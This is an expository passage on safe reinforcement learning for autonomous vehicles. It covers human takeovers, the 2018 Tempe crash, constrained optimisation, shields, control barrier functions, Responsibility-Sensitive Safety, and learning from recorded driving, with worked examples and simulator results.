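Most of the driving involves no intervention and so has no label. There the software passes values backwards in time, using the critic's rule with the reward removed:

$$Q(s,a) \approx \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

The full method estimates a probability distribution instead of a single value and adds a bonus for varied actions, but the principle is the same. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the policy would still choose the action that the operator overrode. The action one step earlier then gets a value of about −0.9, and the action ten steps, or one second, earlier gets about −0.35. So the policy learns to avoid what leads up to an intervention as well as the mistake itself.

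Training lasted 100,000 steps, which Li and colleagues put at about two hours, although at ten steps a second it comes to nearly 2.8 hours. For the first 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes, the vehicle behaved almost at random and the operator often took over. Over the next 30,000 steps it learned to drive straight, but its speed kept fluctuating. At around 50,000 steps the researchers introduced more complex scenes with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and takeovers rose sharply before falling by 60,000 steps. From 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete the route without help. It then drove a second route that it had not trained on, and got past an obstacle, a stationary vehicle and a busy junction.

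This order matters for safety because it suggests that the wildest exploration was over before the vehicle encountered much traffic. The takeover rate is also an incomplete measure of danger, since it counts the times the operator stepped in but leaves out any close pass the operator let go.

For collisions, the evidence comes from a simulator, where a person supervised the learner on a screen and could take over with a gaming wheel. Li and colleagues compared H-DSAC with PPO, SAC and DSAC, three standard reinforcement learning algorithms that explored with no human help:

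| Method | Training steps | Collisions in training | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Success rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,000,000 | 45,120 | 45.1 | 44% |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 7,940 | 7.9 | 73% |
| DSAC | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 7.4 | 77% |
| H-DSAC, with a human supervisor | 50,000 | 32 | 0.64 | 83% |
| Human driving alone | 50,000 | 23 | 0.46 | 97% |

H-DSAC had about 230 times fewer collisions than DSAC, but it trained for a twentieth as long, so it had about twelve times fewer collisions per step. The supervisor drove for about 30% of the steps, and the learner still crashed 1.4 times as often as a human driving alone.

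The same group had already trained a vehicle on this campus for 100,000 steps with a related method, C-HAC. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 50,000 simulated steps with a supervisor take about an hour, so 32 collisions is about one every two minutes. We should not expect that rate on a real road, because the simulated roads were full of randomly placed obstacles and a person at a screen feels no danger. Still, having a human ready to take over did not prevent the collisions.

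### Handing part of the job to software

Supervising a learner is tiring and expensive, so several groups have tried to automate parts of it. One approach keeps a conventional driving policy in charge and lets the learned policy act only when it is likely to do better. In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021) let the learned policy intervene only where the rule-based policy seemed to perform poorly and confidence in the learned one was high.

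In *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) extended this to a car that improves from data it collects while driving. Training on more data does not always make a policy better, which is a safety problem if the policy is on the road. Their method is meant to guarantee that further training never makes performance worse, and in their tests it matched or beat the default policy at every stage. They tested it in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, which they also demonstrated at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. Xinhua's *Chinese scientists develop new method to guarantee self-driving safety* described the cars as teaching themselves to handle unfamiliar situations as they drive.

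The method is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the default policy, so if the default policy misjudges a child stepping out between parked cars, the method may too. Confidence also depends on data, which is scarcest in dangerous situations. The abstract does not describe the traffic around the experimental vehicle, so the demonstration is weak evidence about learning on busy public roads.

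Lee, Kwon and Seo (2024), in *Autonomous Algorithm for Training Autonomous Vehicles with Minimal Human Intervention*, tried to reduce the work of ending each trial and driving the car back to the start. Their software measures how unfamiliar a situation is by training one network to predict the output of another with fixed random weights. The predictions are poor in situations the car has rarely encountered. When the prediction error passes a threshold, the software ends the trial and a rule-based policy drives the car to its next starting point. Most trials ended near the start early in training, but trials ended closer to the goal as the car gained experience.

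The experiments covered five tasks: a detour, three kinds of junction without traffic signals, and a roundabout. An ordinary learner needed a person to reset the car after every trial, or 500 to 600 times per task. The new method cut this to between 47 and 104 resets, and success rates changed by no more than one percentage point. The method is meant for real cars, but all these experiments took place in the CARLA simulator. Some of the remaining resets followed collisions, because a person had to move any car that had crashed and could not continue.

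Ending a trial when the situation is unfamiliar resembles the rule for asking a mentor in Plaut and colleagues' follow-up work. It has a similar weakness, because familiar situations can also be dangerous. If a car has passed a school gate a thousand times, the software will detect nothing unfamiliar there until a child runs out.

*ReBound* (2026) describes a real one-tenth-scale vehicle that learned to drive fast on a closed course, recovering from its own collisions. People only had to put it on the course and change its batteries. It could hit things without hurting anyone because it was so small.

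### Reaction time and time to collision

How much harm a safety driver can prevent depends on how quickly they react. Suppose the car is passing a cyclist with a gap of 1.5 metres and a random command accelerates it sideways, towards the cyclist, at *a* = 2 metres per second squared. If nobody intervenes, it reaches the cyclist in about 1.2 seconds. The driver reacts after τ seconds and steers away at *b* = 4 metres per second squared. By then the car already has some sideways speed, and it keeps drifting until the correction has cancelled it. The total drift is

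$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

If the driver reacts in half a second, the car drifts 0.4 metres. If the driver takes one second, the car drifts 1.5 metres and touches the cyclist, and after 1.5 seconds it would have drifted 3.4 metres. The driver therefore has less than one second to react, rather than 1.2 seconds.

The driver spends part of that second deciding whether anything is wrong. After half a second the car has drifted only 25 centimetres, which could be ordinary wandering within the lane. An exploring car makes many odd movements that soon stop, so the driver has to guess which ones will continue. Taking the wheel at every odd movement protects the cyclist but prevents the car from learning where its actions would have led, while waiting to let it learn uses up the safety margin.

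Low speed made this much easier on the private road. At 10 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres during a one-second reaction and can stop in roughly another half metre. At 44 mph, it travels 20 metres in that second and needs about 21 more to stop, even when braking hard at 0.92 g, the rate police calculated for the vehicle in the crash described next.

### Fading attention and the crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was running developmental driving software on a fixed test route and was not exploring. An operator sat in the driver's seat, and the company relied on that operator to prevent this kind of accident.

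The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time it did, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as it was designed to do, partly to give the operator time to take over.

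The operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction in its finding of probable cause, but it also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying proper attention to an automated system that rarely fails. Research on factory monitoring, air traffic control and aviation has found the same tendency, and people get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had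 driven it about 50,000 times. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

Uber had also removed some protections. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber's software switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. In those simulations, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 cases and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

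For a learning car, complacency undermines one of the main safety arguments. In their work on C-HAC, Li and colleagues cite an upper limit on the chance of failure under human supervision:

$$V \le \frac{\kappa + \epsilon}{1-\gamma} + K'\gamma\left(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\right)^2$$

ε is the probability that the human's own action is unsafe, κ is the probability that the human fails to step in when the car acts unsafely, and K′ reflects how much the human tolerates. If γ is 0.99, K′ is 1, and ε and κ are both one in 10,000, the limit is about 2%. If κ rises to one in 1,000, the limit rises to 11%. The formula treats κ as a small constant, but the research on complacency implies that it grows as the car improves.

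Supervised learning gets safer over time only if the car's rate of dangerous moves falls by a larger factor than the safety driver's miss rate rises. As an invented example, suppose an untrained car makes 60 dangerous moves an hour and its driver misses one in 10,000, which leaves 0.006 uncorrected moves an hour. After training, the car makes only one dangerous move an hour, but the bored driver misses one in 100, so the uncorrected rate rises to 0.01. If the driver had missed only one in 1,000, the rate would have fallen by more than 80%. A falling takeover rate is therefore not enough to demonstrate safety.

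Early in training, a car that makes mistakes every few seconds probably keeps its driver more alert than Uber's car did. The driver's attention seems more likely to lapse later, when the car appears competent but is still trying new things. The vehicle on the campus took an afternoon to go from near-random driving to completing its route.

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed cameras that raise an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking active while its own software was driving. Monitoring should prevent many lapses of attention like the one in Tempe, but even an attentive driver would have no more than a second to save the cyclist.

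### What interventions can teach

Interventions teach the car less as it improves, as Kendall and colleagues acknowledged in 2018. The safety driver intervened 34 times in 250 metres under the random policy but never under the best learned policy, which left no sign of what the car was still doing wrong.

A developer can get more takeovers by moving to harder roads, as happened on the campus, but this also brings back the danger. The alternative is to drive much further. If a car needed one takeover every 1,000 miles, a single vehicle driving day and night at 30 mph would take about 42 years to collect the 11,162 takeovers that Ren and colleagues used. A large fleet could collect them quickly, but its drivers would be ordinary motorists or testers with long, uneventful stretches between takeovers.

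The car can also learn the wrong lesson from a takeover. Ren and colleagues found that drivers sometimes take over when the car's plan was reasonable, and sometimes act later than they should. More than a third of the takeovers were about navigation, such as a missed right turn, and only 22% were about avoiding obstacles. A method that labels every overridden action −1 treats all of these as equally bad mistakes.

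Correcting for poor timing made a large difference. When Ren and colleagues trained the deployed model to copy what had happened in the recordings, its success rate in reconstructed traffic scenes rose from 70.9% to 75.3%. The rate rose to 81.6% when they moved the human's correction earlier in half-second steps and trained another network to choose between these versions and other possible paths. They needed this network because a correction that was right when the driver made it could take the car off the road if it came earlier on a sharp bend.

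*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) also starts from takeovers. The expert's intervention prevents the accident, and the recording is used to rebuild the scene so that the policy can practise there by trial and error. The paper avoids large-scale trial and error in real environments because of the safety risks and the cost.

Even perfect interventions would mainly teach the car to drive like its supervisor. A human may wait behind a slow vehicle when overtaking would be safe, and a car that learns only from that human will wait too. C-HAC tries to overcome this limit with a second stage, in which a copy of the human-guided policy explores without a human and learns from rewards. The copy takes control only when the software estimates at least an 85% chance that its action is better than the human-guided policy's.

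In the simulator, this second stage raised the success rate from 83% to 91%, but performance first fell by about 20%. Without the confidence test it fell by 50%, and when the researchers also removed the human-guided policy, it fell by 70%. The car averaged 140 collisions over the second stage's 950,000 steps. This was a lower rate per step than under supervision, because the policy had improved by then. On a road, though, each collision would have involved a real vehicle, obstacle or person. On the campus, a human supervised the vehicle throughout its 100,000 training steps.

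## Constraints on learning and filters on actions

A safety driver needs most of a second to notice and correct a bad action, and tends to notice less as the car improves. A safety filter is separate software that checks every action before the car takes it and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. It can rule out whole classes of crash, but only while its assumptions about the road hold. Developers can also add a constraint to the training objective. This limits how much harm the policy causes on average, so it allows some crashes by design.

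### Maximising reward under a limit on cost

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps two scores. The reward *r* measures progress, and a separate cost *c* records harm, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost is no higher than a limit *d*:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

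Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. They usually solve it by turning the limit into a price. If *J_r* and *J_c* stand for the two expectations, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of expected cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

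$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The step size η sets how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it.

Suppose a fast way of driving earns a reward of 10 per trip and crashes on 3% of trips, while a careful one earns 9 and crashes on 0.5%. The limit is 0.01 crashes per trip, η is 50 and λ starts at zero. The car first drives fast, and each update raises λ by 50 × 0.02 = 1. Careful driving becomes the better choice only when 0.025λ exceeds 1, which takes about 40 updates. Until then the car crashes three times as often as the limit allows. Once it drives carefully, each update lowers λ by 0.25, so fast driving becomes the better choice again after about four updates. The car ends up driving fast for one update in five. Its average crash rate is then exactly 0.01, because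 training favors fast driving, which earns more reward, as often as the limit allows.

The crash penalty rises until the policy meets the limit, so the designer does not have to guess its size, as in the overtaking example. Each update still needs an estimate of *J_c*, but crashes are too rare to estimate it well. As violations become rarer, the learner has less to learn from, and *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main reason constrained methods often fail to reach zero violations.

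Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, is the field's historical reference point. Each CPO update searches within a small distance of the current policy for the best one that is predicted to meet the cost limit. Hu and colleagues describe CPO as the first method of its type with a guarantee of steady improvement, but also as computationally demanding and sensitive to sampling errors. In practice, the cost of the next policy is estimated from a limited batch of driving, so a batch without crashes can also make this estimate misleading.

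### What a limit of 0.01 permits

A limit of 0.01 collisions per trip permits one crash in every 100 trips. If trips average ten miles, that is a crash every 1,000 miles, about 526 times the reported rate for human drivers. Matching human drivers would require a limit of about 0.00002 collisions per trip. Showing that a finished policy met that limit would take some 158,000 trips without a crash.

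The limit also applies to an average over all trips. If only one trip in 50 went through an awkward junction, a car could crash on half of those trips and still satisfy the limit, as long as it never crashed anywhere else. The constraint would offer no protection to the people who live near that junction.

The limit may also not apply to exploration. Some algorithms learn only from the current policy's driving, so the policy subject to the limit is also the one driving on the road. Others, called off-policy, reuse stored experience and can explore by driving differently from the policy they are training. They need less driving, but the basic method does not keep the exploring car within the limit.

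### Results in driving simulators

One way to help a constrained learner is to warn it before a violation. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, trained a second network to predict how many steps remain until the next collision or departure from the road, up to 60 steps ahead. The policy receives this prediction along with its ordinary observations. They added the prediction to five constrained algorithms, including CPO, and trained each on 5,000 recorded scenes from Waymo's open dataset and, separately, on 5,000 Boston scenes from the planning dataset nuPlan. The MetaDrive simulator replayed the scenes with background traffic that could react. The table gives average results on 1,000 other scenes from the same dataset, without the prediction and then with it.

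| Algorithm | Waymo: cost | Waymo: reached destination | nuPlan: cost | nuPlan: reached destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |
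| Replay of the recorded drivers | 0.16 | 100% | 0.07 | 100% |

The prediction lowered the cost for four algorithms on the Waymo scenes but more than doubled it for two on the nuPlan scenes. Only P3O improved on both measures in both datasets. A car can incur the cost of 2 repeatedly in one scene, so these averages are not crash rates. Every algorithm did far worse than the recorded drivers, and even the best one on the Waymo scenes left the road in 9% of them. The prediction helped most clearly when Keswani and Bhattacharyya added noise to the simulated lidar. The cost of plain CPO rose from about 2 to more than 10, while the cost of CPO with the prediction stayed below 3.

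A constraint can also make a car cover less of its route without making it safer. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compiles results from a MetaDrive benchmark in which the standard algorithm SAC covered 68% of the average route and crashed in 18% of scenarios. A constrained version covered 25% and crashed in 21%.

In March 2026, a method called COX-Q addressed exploration itself. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, start from a learner that shifts its actions towards those that might bring a higher reward than it now expects. They limit the size of the shift so that the estimated cost stays within the limit:

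$$\eta^{*} = \min\Big(\eta,\; \frac{d - \hat{C}}{s}\Big)$$

Here η is the largest shift ever allowed, Ĉ is the estimated cost of the current action, and *s* is the rate at which cost rises as the action shifts. If the limit is 0.01, the estimate is 0.004 and each unit of shift adds 0.02, the learner may shift by 0.3. If the estimate already exceeds the limit and a shift would raise it further, the shift is zero. When reward and cost pull in opposite directions in such a situation, the method also removes the part of the shift that would raise the cost.

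They tested it in SMARTS, a simulator in which the surrounding cars react. The tasks were overtaking on a two-lane highway and turning left across traffic at a crossroads and at a T-junction, both without traffic lights. Each method trained for 512,000 steps of a quarter of a second, about 36 hours of driving, and then made 2,000 test trips per task. Each cell below gives the number of collisions and road departures during training, then the number of collisions in the test trips.

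| Method | Overtaking | Crossroads | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO-PID | 3,697 / 331 | 4,969 / 183 | 5,513 / 195 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,570 / 194 | 1,755 / 33 | 1,965 / 55 |
| CAL | 1,544 / 186 | 739 / 23 | 1,675 / 36 |
| ORAC | 3,215 / 97 | 3,589 / 18 | 3,837 / 28 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 / 99 | 1,123 / 12 | 1,794 / 21 |

COX-Q had at most about half as many training accidents as ORAC, which explores in a similar way but without the limit on exploration. It also had about half as many test collisions as CAL, which does not seek out promising actions, but it had more training accidents than CAL on all three tasks. Each method was trained only once per task, so the small differences are unreliable.

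None of these figures would be acceptable on a road. At the crossroads, COX-Q had an accident about every two minutes of training. The nominal limit was 0.01 and each unsafe event carried a penalty of 10, so the limit allowed one event in 1,000 trips. In the tests, COX-Q had between 7 and 52 per 1,000, depending on the task. The researchers had deliberately set a limit so strict that the car would exceed it throughout training, to see how the method performed. They acknowledge that the method cannot control the penalties from exploration early on, when its penalty estimates are still poor. Those estimates come from critics, which learn the penalty for a crash from crashes recorded during training.

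Li, Kooij and Spaan also warn about badly chosen penalties. When they penalized collisions more heavily than other violations, which is common practice, the car learned to drive off the road and accept the smaller penalty instead of learning to avoid collisions. On a street, that could take it onto the pavement. They then gave every unsafe event the same penalty. Penalizing near misses, such as a short time to collision, sped up early learning but produced a worse final policy than plain accident penalties. This weakens the case for using distance measures in place of rare crashes.

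Hu and colleagues also counted crashes during training. On a long simulated route with junctions, a roundabout and a highway, SAC averaged 556 collisions in 2,000 training trips. A Lagrangian constraint reduced this to 454. Their own method, which uses a learned model of the traffic to predict the risk of an action, reduced it to 284, or about one trip in seven.

### Shields

A filter works on each action rather than on the average. A safety driver acts as a slow filter. In the cyclist example, the car drifted 1.5 metres during the driver's one-second reaction time. If software made the same correction after a tenth of a second, the car would drift 1.5 centimetres.

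In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build such a filter, called a shield, before learning begins. They write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the car never enters the junction on red". They also need a simplified model of how the car and its surroundings can move. The software then treats driving as a game in which the surroundings move first and the car responds. It starts with the set of all states that break no rule. It removes each state in which some move by the surroundings would leave the car with no action that keeps it in the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. From any remaining state, the car can stay safe indefinitely, as long as the surroundings behave as the model allows. The shield allows only actions that keep the car in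 this final set.

Because of the deletions, the shield blocks actions that would make a later crash unavoidable. In a simple example, a car approaches a wall on a grid. At each step it raises its speed by one, keeps it, or lowers it by one, and then moves that many cells. From speed 3, full braking carries it 2 cells, then 1, then none, so it needs 3 free cells. If it has 7 and keeps its speed, it has 4 left, which is enough. If it accelerates, it has 3 left at speed 4, from which it needs 6, so it will hit the wall within two steps whatever it does. The shield therefore forbids acceleration at speed 3 when the wall is still 7 cells away.

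Developers can place a shield before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after the learner, where it replaces unsafe choices. With the shield placed before the learner, an epsilon-greedy car would still pick at random, but only from the safe list. The protection does not depend on how much the car has learned, so it holds from the first random action. Alshiekh and colleagues also design the shield to interfere as little as possible, so the learner can choose freely wherever the model shows no danger.

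A shield's safety guarantee depends on its model, which must include everything that the real surroundings can do. That is hard to ensure for pedestrians. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that developers seldom know the true probabilities of what will happen next. Their shield uses a range of possible probabilities and requires safety, at a chosen level of confidence, under the worst values in the range. They prove that it allows every policy that is safe in this sense and no others. Developers can estimate the range from samples, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability, and someone must collect the samples without causing the accidents that the shield is meant to prevent.

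### Control barrier functions

A shield divides the world into discrete states, while steering and speed vary continuously. A control barrier function *h* gives each state a number that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter allows an action only if *h* does not fall too fast:

$$\dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha\, h(s)$$

The dot means rate of change, and α sets how quickly the car may approach the edge. If the proposed action breaks this condition, the filter substitutes the closest action that satisfies it.

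For a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at distance *x* and speed *v* and can brake at 4 m/s², a natural choice is the distance left over after full braking:

$$h = x - \frac{v^2}{2\times 4}$$

With α set to 1 per second, the condition becomes a ceiling on acceleration of 4(*h*/*v* − 1). At 10 m/s the car needs 12.5 metres to stop, and the filter takes over gradually as the car nears that distance from the obstacle. At 40 metres the ceiling is 7 m/s², which is more than an ordinary car can reach, so the filter has no effect. At 22.5 metres the ceiling is zero, so the car may keep its speed but not increase it. At 17.5 metres it must brake at 2 m/s² or more, and at 12.5 metres at the full 4 m/s².

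The guarantee depends on the car being able to brake at 4 m/s². If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop, but the filter still lets it continue at full speed with 22.5 metres left. Hu and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, arguing that the theoretical guarantee requires an accurate model, which is difficult to build for complex traffic.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

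Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of such rules for driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. They don't guarantee that it will avoid every crash, because a car boxed in by traffic cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it.

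The best-known rule sets the distance to the car in front. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) gives the formula in this form:

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\max})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

The rear car travels at *v_r* and the front car at *v_f*. The formula covers the case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at *b*_max. The rear car accelerates at *a*_max during its response time ρ and then brakes at only *b*_min. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

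Take two cars at 20 m/s (45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², minimum braking of 4 and maximum braking of 8. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it responds, by which time it is travelling at 21 m/s:

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 10.25 + 55.125 - 25 \approx 40.4 \text{ m}$$

At that speed, the gap is about two seconds long, which is what driving instructors commonly teach.

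A similar formula gives a safe distance to the side. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that the situation counts as dangerous only if the car is too close both lengthwise and sideways, so a car may drive next to another in the neighbouring lane. While the distance is safe, the car may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits. When the distance is no longer safe, the car must carry out a prescribed "proper response" within its response time, according to *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023). In the example, a learning car could try any acceleration at a gap of 60 metres, but at 40 metres it would have to brake at 4 m/s² or more. Further rules cover cutting in, right of way and blocked views.

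A large advantage of a fixed filter is that engineers can verify it once and leave it alone while the learned policy keeps changing, without losing the protection. Test miles count only for the version that drove them, whereas RSS applies however the developer builds the planner. Waymo's driverless cars also have a separate onboard layer that validates what the driving model proposes. The argument for a fixed filter covers only the crashes that the filter can prevent.

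### Where filters fail

A filter can keep a safe distance only from things that the car has detected and measured accurately. If the sensors measure the front car's speed as 22 m/s when it is 20, the formula gives 35.1 metres, which is more than five metres too short. A filter would not have helped in the Tempe crash if it had relied on the same faulty predictions of the pedestrian's path as the driving software. Giving the filter its own sensors and movement predictions helps prevent one mistake from disabling both the filter and the driving software.

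The values in the formula are also assumptions. If a designer allows for ice by setting minimum braking to 1 m/s² and leaves the other values unchanged, the required gap grows from 40 to 206 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) concludes that applying worst-case values everywhere would produce a car few people would want to use. It proposes dividing driving conditions into small regions, each with its own proof, but the car then has to recognise which region it is in.

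Hidden pedestrians present the same choice. Suppose a child could step out from between parked vans three metres ahead. With a response time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop within three metres only at 4 m/s (9 mph) or less. A filter that allowed for this everywhere would make the car crawl past every row of parked vehicles. Allowing a higher speed means accepting that the car will sometimes hit somebody. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes choosing the values as balancing safety against usefulness, and adds that the right balance depends on local culture. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want developers to settle the values with regulators.

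Other road users can also behave in ways that the rules assume they won't. The formula assumes that the front car needs at least 25 metres to stop. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, the rear car still needs 65.4 metres under the formula's assumptions, so a gap of 40.4 metres may be too short. If every driver followed RSS, no collisions would occur, but *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to assume that they all will.

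Shields and barrier functions guarantee safety only from states inside the safe set, and another driver's swerve can put the car outside it, where there may be no safe action left. The filter then has to choose the least harmful action, and the safety proof doesn't cover that choice. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the method, notes that even proper responses may be harsh on passengers. Its worked proof covers two vehicles driving in the same direction in a single lane, and busier scenes need further rules and proofs.

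### What a policy learns behind a filter

When a filter replaces an action, the developer has to decide which of the two actions the software should record with the resulting reward. Suppose the policy proposes pushing into a small gap, the filter brakes instead, and the reward is 0.2. If the software records 0.2 for pushing in, the critic will learn to rate pushing in as highly as braking. The policy may then keep proposing it, and the filter will have to intervene every time. If the software records 0.2 for braking, the record is accurate, but the critic gets no data about pushing in and may continue to overrate it.

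Developers can penalize the policy each time the filter acts. The policy then learns to propose safe actions itself, which also gives some protection if the filter later fails. But the penalty teaches the policy to avoid triggering the filter, which is slightly different from avoiding danger. If the filter brakes unnecessarily on narrow streets, the policy learns to stay away from them.

A learner may also settle at the edge of what the filter allows. If shorter gaps earn more reward, training will tend to bring the car to 40.4 metres and keep it there. A speed error of 2 m/s would do no harm to a car that usually leaves 60 metres, but it removes part of the margin from one that always drives at the limit. Training under a filter can therefore make the filter's errors matter more often. This also means that the filter's record with one policy is not enough to predict how it will perform with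 the next.

A filter also keeps the learner away from dangerous states, so the policy gets no practice in them. If the system fails to detect an object and the car enters such a state anyway, neither the filter nor the policy is prepared for it. Some researchers therefore prefer to create such failures deliberately in simulation.

### A planner that adapts only some of its parts

SAFER (Qu and colleagues, November 2026) combines staged failures with learning during driving. The team first had deliberately weak drivers make mistakes in the CARLA simulator, which produced 22 million steps with more than 30,000 collisions. A more skilled policy labelled every state with the action it would have taken there. The team then used these data to train a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from a planned sequence of actions.

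Every tenth of a second, the planner scores 270 candidate sequences for the next 1.6 seconds:

$$\text{score} = \text{predicted return} - 50 \times \text{predicted collision risk}$$

The planner averages the best candidates, giving more weight to higher scores, and carries out the first action. Most of the exploration therefore takes place inside the model, and the car does not try every odd manoeuvre the planner considers. The risk term, like λ, penalises risky plans without excluding them, so a plan with some predicted risk can still be selected if its predicted return is high enough.

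While the car drives, the software keeps training the parts that predict how the scene will change, how much reward a plan will earn and how likely the plan is to end in a collision, because recorded outcomes are enough to correct them. It does not update the encoder that turns observations into numbers, the network that proposes an initial plan or the estimate of long-term value. The last two were trained on the expert's labels, which are not available during driving, and a value estimate trained on the planner's own results would build on its own mistakes. Half of each training batch comes from the original data, so that new training does not erase what the model learned from it. The planner scores its plans with slowly updated copies of the reward and risk predictors, so that the scores do not jump after every update.

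About 28 hours of this adaptation, all in simulation, reduced collisions with vehicles from 28.3 to 20.6 per 100 km and collisions with pedestrians from 12.7 to 8.8. When the researchers let only the scene predictions adapt, collisions with pedestrians did not fall. The overall driving score improved in the towns where the car had driven while adapting, but not in the two towns new to it. Even after adapting, the car hit a vehicle or a pedestrian about every 3.4 km. The simulated traffic was dense, so this is not an estimate of the collision rate on real roads, but it is far worse than human drivers' performance.

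From one second before impact, the risk predictor gave at least 95% of recorded collisions a probability above one half. A later version, also retrained with more pedestrian encounters, did so for only about 4% of the planner's own collisions with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians. Part of the reason is that the planner avoids the crashes it foresees, so the ones that still happen tend to be those it missed. Qu and colleagues also prove that a planner which picks the highest-scoring plan will on average overrate that plan, even if the model is unbiased about each plan taken separately, because the chosen plan tends to be one whose random error raised its score. A learned risk estimate is therefore least reliable for the plans that the car carries out.

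Freezing some parts limits what can change, but it does not limit what the car will do, because the adapted parts determine which plan the car follows. On a real car, this would be learning in the field, and each update would put an untested combination of frozen and adapted parts on the road. Qu and colleagues have tested SAFER only in the simulators CARLA and MetaDrive. In CARLA it received an exact overhead view of the road, vehicles and pedestrians, which no real car has. The researchers write that a car cannot gather experience of failure on public roads, and they propose staging failures on a proving ground with a safety driver.

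## Learning from recorded driving

Constraints and filters make trials on the road less dangerous, but the car still has to carry them out. Offline reinforcement learning avoids trials during training because the policy learns only from a fixed set of recordings. This protects other road users during that period, but it also prevents the learner from testing actions whose value it may have estimated wrongly. The policy's new choices therefore remain untested in real traffic until it first drives there.

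### From recordings to a policy

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a setting in which the developer has a dataset *D* of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. The drivers may have been people or an earlier version of the software, and researchers call their way of driving the behaviour policy, π_b. Training adds nothing to the dataset, and the new policy drives only after training is complete.

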